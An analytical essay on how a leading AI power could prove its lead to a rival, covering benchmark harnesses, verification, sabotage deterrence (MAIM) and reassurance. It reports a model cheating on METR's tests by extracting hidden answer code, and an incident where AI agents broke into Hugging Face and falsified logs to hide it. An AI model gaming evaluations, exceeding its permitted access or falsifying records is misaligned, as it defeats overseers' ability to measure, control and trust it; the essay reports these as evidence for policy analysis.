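In 2026 the United States leads in AI, and China is its closest competitor. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can run those models on their own computers. Even so, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so Beijing presumably finds American progress at least as hard to judge.

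### Little to photograph

American satellites could find Soviet missile bases because each base needed launch pads, a railway line and housing. An AI model is a file of numbers. Its owner can copy it or move it to another country without changing anything a satellite could see.

Satellites can photograph the data centres where companies train and run their models, but computing power is only a rough guide to capability, even though more of it generally produces better models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In early 2025 the American company xAI released its model Grok 3 a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computation to train, yet R1 scored 139.3 on the index and Grok 3 scored 138.7. The result is partly explained by R1 working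 through problems at length before answering, which a photograph of a data centre could not have shown.

A rival can learn much more about a released model by using it. But companies also have unreleased models, and the public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests that the owner's private version would carry out. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that some Chinese models aren't public either. He thinks the real gap between the two countries could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

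### One model, several scores

Even people with direct access to a model can get very different results from it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The model has to work out each game's rules and goals for itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent, which differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. Astra's scores also varied with how much it reasoned before each move, and ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent across all settings.

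Both of the best scores are correct. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. But a state using Astra for real work would choose the set-up that worked best, so a rival that looked only at the lower score might underestimate the model.

Confusing the two harnesses can also inflate a lead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra led by about 55 points instead of 92. TNW had published the misleading comparison itself. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much harness settings could raise scores.

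METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had a different problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

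| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The usual method makes sense for judging how well a model does its assigned work. But a rival worried about hacking might reasonably care about the cheating, since exploiting bugs in a test takes similar skill to exploiting bugs in other software.

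METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A foreign government would have more reason than most readers to be suspicious of the evaluation.

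### Who sets the tests

Some tests no longer separate a leader from its rivals, because all the best models get nearly everything right. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models. The results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* include the following.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
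|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 percent | 96 percent |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 percent | 90 percent |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78 percent | 44 percent |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 percent | 32 percent, estimated from a sample |

A rival that looked only at the mathematics results would see no lead. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

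There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's figure. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. PortBench, however, is private. This keeps developers from training their models on the answers, but it also keeps Beijing from checking the result. CAISI isn't neutral, either. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes it as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

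Developers have their own reasons to look strong. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, test scores directly affect the share prices of some Chinese AI companies and help them raise money. It adds that many AI companies buy training data for the tests where they are behind. This can raise a model's scores much more than it improves its performance on other tasks.

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted 19 tests on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but an outside index ranked Sol higher.

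American companies also grade their own models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI decides which of its own danger thresholds its models have reached. A "High" rating for hacking ability is more believable than a boast because it obliges the company to add safeguards, but a rival may still suspect that the rating is advertising.

### From a capable model to military power

A rival that knew exactly how good a model was would still have to work out how much it would matter in a war. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that AI is more like electricity, which is useful because of the things that run on it, than a military capability in itself. Lonergan adds that secrecy and the difficulty of seeing how models work make AI capabilities especially hard to signal.

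Some scholars expect AI to have only modest military effects. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay think it will help most with organisation, planning and logistics, and won't replace human judgement in battle. Edward Geist thinks AI may make military deception more effective, which would make an enemy's nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible.

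The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to a system that people trust in operations. Troops also can't always use the best models. For example, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so soldiers would lose access if an enemy cut their connection.

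The American government also depends on companies that may not agree to every use of their models. Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. A rival could reasonably wonder whether Washington could use the best American models in a war.

But a lead still matters if both sides are equally slow to adopt new models. Suppose A's models are seven months ahead and each side needs two years to put a new model into service. A will still have each generation of models in service seven months before B. If B needs only one year, however, it will have its equivalent model in service after 19 months, five months before A. Estes similarly thinks that once both sides' models are good enough, the advantage goes to whichever side puts them to use faster.

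The delay is probably shortest for cyberattacks, because a model can attack software without anyone building a new weapon around it. In June 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance between the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. Perez points to Ukraine as evidence that armies at war can also adopt AI quickly, as with autonomous drones.

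The size of the American lead also depends on the task. In July an index of general ability ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world. But when the British and American governments assessed its cyberattack skills, it scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That gap is much better evidence to back a threat of cyberattack than a general ranking, though the American models were unnamed. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. A military operation would also require getting into the right network and staying there.

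In the running example, A would strengthen its threat more by showing that its forces can use its AI lead than by proving that the lead is real. The lead would raise A's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent, but only if it is real and A's forces can use it. B is 90 percent sure that the lead is real but only 30 percent sure that A's forces can use it. B therefore sees a 27 percent chance that the lead would help A, puts A's chance of winning at about 58 percent, and will concede 63 units. Perfect proof that the lead is real would raise the concession only to 64. If A instead made B 90 percent sure that A's forces could use the lead, B would concede about 79, which is more than the 75 that A expects from a war.

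### How long the lead lasts

A's lead may also shrink before A can use it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's comparison of scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The most recent estimate is in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

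| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| The Business Times | Best Chinese and American LiveBench scores, October 2026 | 3 percent |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | May reach 9 months |

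The 3 percent figure is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4. It doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to close the gap, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported it as the lowest gap on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed described Chinese companies as falling behind under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying American models.

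Individual rankings change even faster. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth by September, as American companies released newer models.

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a better "teacher". Just Security notes that this is often legitimate and costs less than training a model from scratch. But in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models without permission. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claimed the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies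 thought the Chinese government probably knew.

Mahmood testified to Congress that Chinese developers distil an American model by setting up fraudulent accounts, asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is hard to prevent while a model is on sale to the public. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American government's plan would worry China's AI companies much.

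The number of tokens doesn't show how much ability the Chinese companies gained. Moonshot is one of the accused companies, yet its Kimi K3 was still far behind in the cyber assessment. American models may have refused to answer the questions that would have helped most. But a rival that questions the public models also learns what they can do, so distillation can both shorten a lead and help the rival measure it.

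A rival that stole the model's weights would have the complete model and could test it in private, provided it had enough chips to run it. The owner might not notice the theft, because its own copy would still be there, and could go on making threats based on a lead it had already lost.

A short lead also gives the rival a reason to stall. If B expects to catch up in seven months, it can agree to talks, ask for more evidence and wait. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief. Bessent may be right about China's motive, but agreeing to talk commits China to very little and would also be a sensible way to gain time.

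### What a mistaken rival would do

A rival may dismiss a real lead. Its own companies have reasons to report that they have almost caught up, and the easier tests will seem to confirm this. The rival also knows that the leader would claim to be ahead even if it weren't. A government that made this mistake would stand firm when it should compromise, as Russia did against Japan in 1904. It might also leave its networks poorly defended against attacks it didn't think possible.

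A rival may instead believe in a lead that is inflated or doesn't exist. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how Americans make this mistake about China by treating ambitions as achievements, resources as capabilities and a few examples as the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into an AI lead. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

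Chinese officials could make the same mistakes about the United States. They might treat an American company's forecast of superintelligence as a description of something it already has, or assume that a huge new data centre contains a much better model. A government that overestimated the lead might concede more than it needed to. It might also spend heavily to catch up, as the United States did during the missile gap, or attack before the lead grew.

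B can still make either mistake if it settles on an estimate in the middle. Suppose B thinks A's lead is equally likely to give A an 80 percent chance of winning or to make no difference. B then puts A's chance at 65 percent and will concede up to 70 units. If the lead is real, A holds out for 75 and they fight, which leaves B with 15 units instead of the 25 it could have kept. If the lead makes no difference, A can get 70 units from B, which would have conceded only 55 had it known.

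Whether or not A's lead is real, B can reduce its losses by securing its networks, distilling A's models and trying to steal its next one. A may therefore provoke these steps by announcing its lead, even if B doesn't believe the announcement.

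## How a leading state could show its AI advantage

If a rival can't measure the leading state's advantage, the state may have to demonstrate it. It can publish results, let outsiders test its models, answer questions the rival sets, brief the rival privately or use its models openly. These options are listed roughly in order of how much they disclose. The state could add a cryptographic proof of a test score to several of them.

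### Results that check themselves

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose B publishes a 600-digit number, and A replies with the two large prime numbers that multiply to give it. B can check the answer on any computer without trusting A or seeing A's model. B would also learn that A could probably break much of B's encryption, which relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

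Mathematical proofs can work similarly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. OpenAI said they included solutions to, or progress on, hundreds of open problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Anyone, including the Chinese government, can run that check.

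A successful check shows that the theorem in Lean is true, but the paper may contain a different argument. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

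Lean also can't show who found a proof, so a bluffing state could hire mathematicians and credit their work to a model. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean code but that AI generated the arguments. Outsiders have to take its word for that. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in its work on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denied.

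The model might also have looked the answer up. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but people had already published those solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

Fraud gets harder as the number of results grows. A few people could fake one proof, but they would struggle to fake hundreds across number theory, geometry and physics. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that releasing more than 700 files at once was a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. A rival government might well see such a release as a demonstration of power too.

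The rival also needs to know about the model's failures. OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which would show whether they were hard or easy. Willison (2026), a programmer, noticed that when OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it didn't say how many attempts had failed.

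Results without Lean code are weaker evidence, because experts have to read them to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Later in October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decided what to do with them. Rivals can't check the proof until the physicists release it.

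Publishing mathematical results reveals little about the model that produced them, but it is also weak evidence of military strength. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that some military problems, like many in mathematics, are hard to solve but easy to check. Examples include breaking codes, designing explosive charges and detecting undersea vehicles. A breakthrough in one of these would worry a rival far more than a theorem would, but publishing it would give the rival the discovery.

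### Tests by outside bodies

An outside body can test a model on tasks the developer hasn't seen and publish only the scores. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, tests whether models can hack through a simulated computer network. This is closer to a military operation than proving a theorem is, because the model has to complete a chain of steps. It also doesn't reveal any flaw that B could fix in a real network.

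But B has to trust the tester, and Beijing has little reason to trust a British agency about an American model. Even if B trusts the tester, a model that gets through an undefended simulated network might fail against a real one. A developer could also go to several testers and report only the best result.

An evaluator working inside the company could catch that trick by seeing the failed attempts and the unreleased models. But they would also learn many of the company's secrets, so A would be reluctant to give the job to anyone B trusted. Both sides might accept a team from a neutral country if its members were expert enough to notice a rigged test.

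### Tasks set by the rival

B would find a test more convincing if B wrote the questions. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a similar test called First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. They gave AI one week to solve the problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI claimed six solutions from an unreleased model and later withdrew one.

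The First Proof problems had never appeared on the internet, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. But OpenAI ran the model itself, so outsiders couldn't see whether anyone had helped it. The correctness of the answers was also hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes.

A stricter version would put B's engineers in the room and set a time limit too short for humans to help the model. Suppose a model as good as A claims would solve 70 percent of B's tasks, while B's own best model solves 40 percent. B sets 20 tasks and requires at least 12 correct answers to pass. The better model would pass about 89 percent of the time, and one no better than B's would pass about 6 percent of the time. If B thought there was a 50 percent chance that A had the lead it claimed, a pass should raise that to about 94 percent.

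A could still mislead B by running the model on far more computing power than A's forces would have in a war. A would also have to hand over the model's answers, and B might choose questions it wanted answered. But A would learn from those questions what B was worried about.

### Private briefings and open use

In a private briefing, A chooses what evidence to show B. Slides and test scores would prove no more than an announcement, because A could invent them. A flaw in B's own software is better evidence, although A can no longer exploit the flaw once B fixes it. B's engineers can confirm the flaw themselves, but they won't know whether a model found it in an hour or a team of people found it in a year.

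Using its AI openly can be the most convincing way for A to show its advantage. Besides trying out and distilling A's public models, B can watch what A does with its AI. If A uses a model in a real attack, B learns that A's forces can make it work outside a test, but B may also learn how to stop the next attack.

Accidents can also provide evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then falsified logs to hide the break-in. OpenAI had little reason to stage something so embarrassing, so the incident is good evidence of hacking ability. It is also evidence that an American company couldn't control its own agents, which makes American promises about how AI will behave harder to believe.

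| Method | What it proves | Who can check | What it gives away | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking results | Someone found a correct answer | Anyone | The answer, but little about the model | Credit people's work to the model |
| Outside tests | The model passed the tester's tasks | The tester, whom B has to trust | Scores to the public, and more to the tester | Pick a friendly tester or an easy network |
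| Tasks set by B, under observation | The model can do what B asks | B | The answers | Use hidden helpers or unrealistic computing power |
| Private briefing | Whatever B can confirm at home | B | The flaws or methods A shows | Present a single success as one of many |
| Open use | The model works outside a test | B, and often others | The method, and perhaps material for copying the model | Credit a human attack to the model |

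Letting B set the tasks probably offers the best balance, because B gets convincing evidence and A gives away only its answers to those tasks. But B has to agree to take part, and it may prefer not to if it expects a demand to follow.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

The United States and China have begun talks that could make such tests easier to arrange. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions showing the other side what a model can do. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which incidents would count and what information each side would share.

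In November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If both governments used the same tests, they would find it easier to believe each other's scores, although exchanging methods would not reveal the scores themselves.

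Washington may not want to go much further. VOA reports that President Trump doesn't want to share the American lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

The incident channel might still reveal capabilities. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. To explain a break-in, a government might have to tell its rival something about what the agent could do.

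### When a lead invites sabotage

B might also respond to convincing evidence by attacking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would risk their survival by waiting, because the leader could either lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dominate the others.

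They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. A rival could escalate in stages:

1. Spy on the developer's staff and buildings.
2. Secretly corrupt the training of a model or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack those sites physically.
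5. Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader can't do much to protect itself. Hypersonic missiles can destroy data centres above ground, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. An AI inspector might examine a project and report only whether it complied with agreed limits.

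Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the position of the leading AI powers. But MAIM is a form of deterrence, so it has the same problem with secrecy as any other threat. They say each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a rival that proved it had a spy inside the leading state's data centre would lose that access. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which gives the saboteur cover. This may help the rival delay the project, but the leading state won't be deterred by a failure that it blames on its own engineers.

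Missiles avoid this problem because A already knows B has them. But A may still doubt that B would risk a nuclear war by firing them at a data centre.

### Would the rival see it coming?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
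| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, and a 17 percent chance that such attacks happen but the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that MAIM could fail as deterrence and still lead to a dangerous conflict.

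One objection is that China may not foresee the United States gaining a decisive lead. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared, and even spies who fully understood a new model might not foresee what it would make possible. Progress would have to be fast enough to give the United States that lead but slow enough for China to notice and respond.

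China also has no obvious point at which to act, because the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, much as states use salami tactics to take territory. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, and that China could show where its limit was by starting with small attacks. But China might hold back if it feared retaliation or expected to catch up. Generous and colleagues also think the limits are unclear, and they worry that a lead of only several months could prompt strikes on AI infrastructure.

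*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes military changes that a lagging state might have to notice. In its example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford to outbuild the attacker. Cheap satellites and underwater drones might also find the submarines that now guarantee retaliation. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

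The lagging state could build more nuclear weapons, but the leader could counter each one for less than it cost to build. The lagging state could also sabotage the leader's AI, though Pimpale thinks this would work only early on. The forecast is speculative, and Delaney lists reasons to think that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. But Pimpale warns that a state that feared losing its deterrent could prepare to launch its missiles faster, long before anyone had built the interceptors.

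When A demonstrates its lead, it removes some of the uncertainty that might have kept B from attacking. If the demonstration raised the first probability in the table from 70 to 90 percent and left the others unchanged, the chance of seriously damaging attacks would rise from 42 to 54 percent.

### Why the threat needs an assurance

To keep B from attacking first, A has to convince B that waiting is safe. In the running example, suppose A and B hold 50 units each and the odds in a war are still even, but A's AI lead may raise its chance of winning to 80 percent by next year. B can expect 45 units if it attacks now, but will be left with 15 if it waits and A then demands all it can.

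If *L* is the chance that the lead arrives and *r* is the chance that A will then leave B's share alone, waiting is worth

50 − 35*L*(1 − *r*)

to B. It will wait only if this comes to at least 45. If B thinks the lead has an even chance of arriving, it has to be 71 percent sure of A's restraint. If A proves that the lead is coming, B has to be 86 percent sure. The better A's evidence, the more reassurance B needs.

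Patell and Guest examine how the United States could provide that reassurance. They use "restraint" to mean a policy of not threatening other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They identify two problems with promising restraint in advance.

The first is the power shift problem. The United States would make the promise now but have to keep it after becoming far stronger. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 35 units in their example. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' goodwill. A fine that looks enormous today could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

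The second problem, called type shift, is that intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same leader may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. So proving that today's government is sincere would not be enough.

Spending money in advance doesn't solve either problem. An aggressive United States would pay just as willingly as a restrained one, since it would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.

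Patell and Guest think giving rivals something they could take away would help. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the United States might capture the chips first, and it would have to put enough of them at risk that losing them would outweigh what it could gain by attacking.

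The United States could also try to build AI that refuses to help dominate other countries. Rivals would have to verify that the models they knew about would refuse and that no secret models would help. To rule out secret models, they might need to track large amounts of American computing power, which would be unusually intrusive.

More modest measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons were on the way, even if the rules were meant to reassure a rival.

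They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure how strong the United States will become, because the rival then needs less reassurance to hold back. In the example, if B saw only a 20 percent chance that A would gain the lead, B would wait even if it were just 29 percent sure that A would show restraint.

### One threat from start to finish

Now suppose A's AI can already disable much of B's military communications. This gives A an 80 percent chance of winning a war, but B still thinks the odds are even. A wants B to remove its missiles from a strait and admit inspectors, which would raise A's share from 50 units to 76.

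1. **Threaten or take?** A could bomb the missiles, but only B can admit inspectors and agree not to rebuild. A therefore needs a threat, although a surprise war would be worth 75 units to it.
2. **What would revealing the capability cost?** A expects B to fix some of its weaknesses, which would cut A's chance of winning to 75 percent. B would then concede up to 80 if it was fully convinced, so A can still demand 76.
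3. **Whom should A tell?** A tells only B. Other states then have no warning to secure their own networks, and B can present the withdrawal as its own decision. The inspectors will make that story harder to maintain.
4. **What does B have to believe?** B will concede 76 only if it puts A's chance of winning at 71 percent or more. If it thinks the AI will either give A a 75 percent chance or make no difference, it has to be 84 percent sure that the AI will work in a war.
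5. **What evidence would be enough?** B sets the 20 tasks described earlier, and A's model passes. B is now 94 percent sure that the model is as good as A claims, but it also has to be about 89 percent sure that A's forces can use it. A could show this by briefly silencing one of B's radar stations at a time it had announced privately. B might treat that as an act of war.
6. **Why should B trust A afterwards?** Suppose B will keep 24 units if A honours the deal, but only 5 if A later makes more demands. If B is fully convinced of A's strength, it expects 20 from a war, so it has to be at least 79 percent sure that A will stop. If A demanded 78 units instead of 76, B would have to be 88 percent sure. Removing the missiles in stages would help, because B could stop if A asked for more.
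7. **How long can A wait?** If A's lead will last about seven months, B has reason to keep asking for more tests. A should settle the number of tests and the deadline when it makes the demand.

The plan can fail even if A's evidence is true. If B is still only 70 percent sure that A's forces can use the model, it will estimate A's chance of winning at about 66 percent and concede at most about 71 units. A would settle for 71 because it has lost the advantage of surprise and a war is now worth only 70 to it. But it could have expected 75 from attacking without warning.
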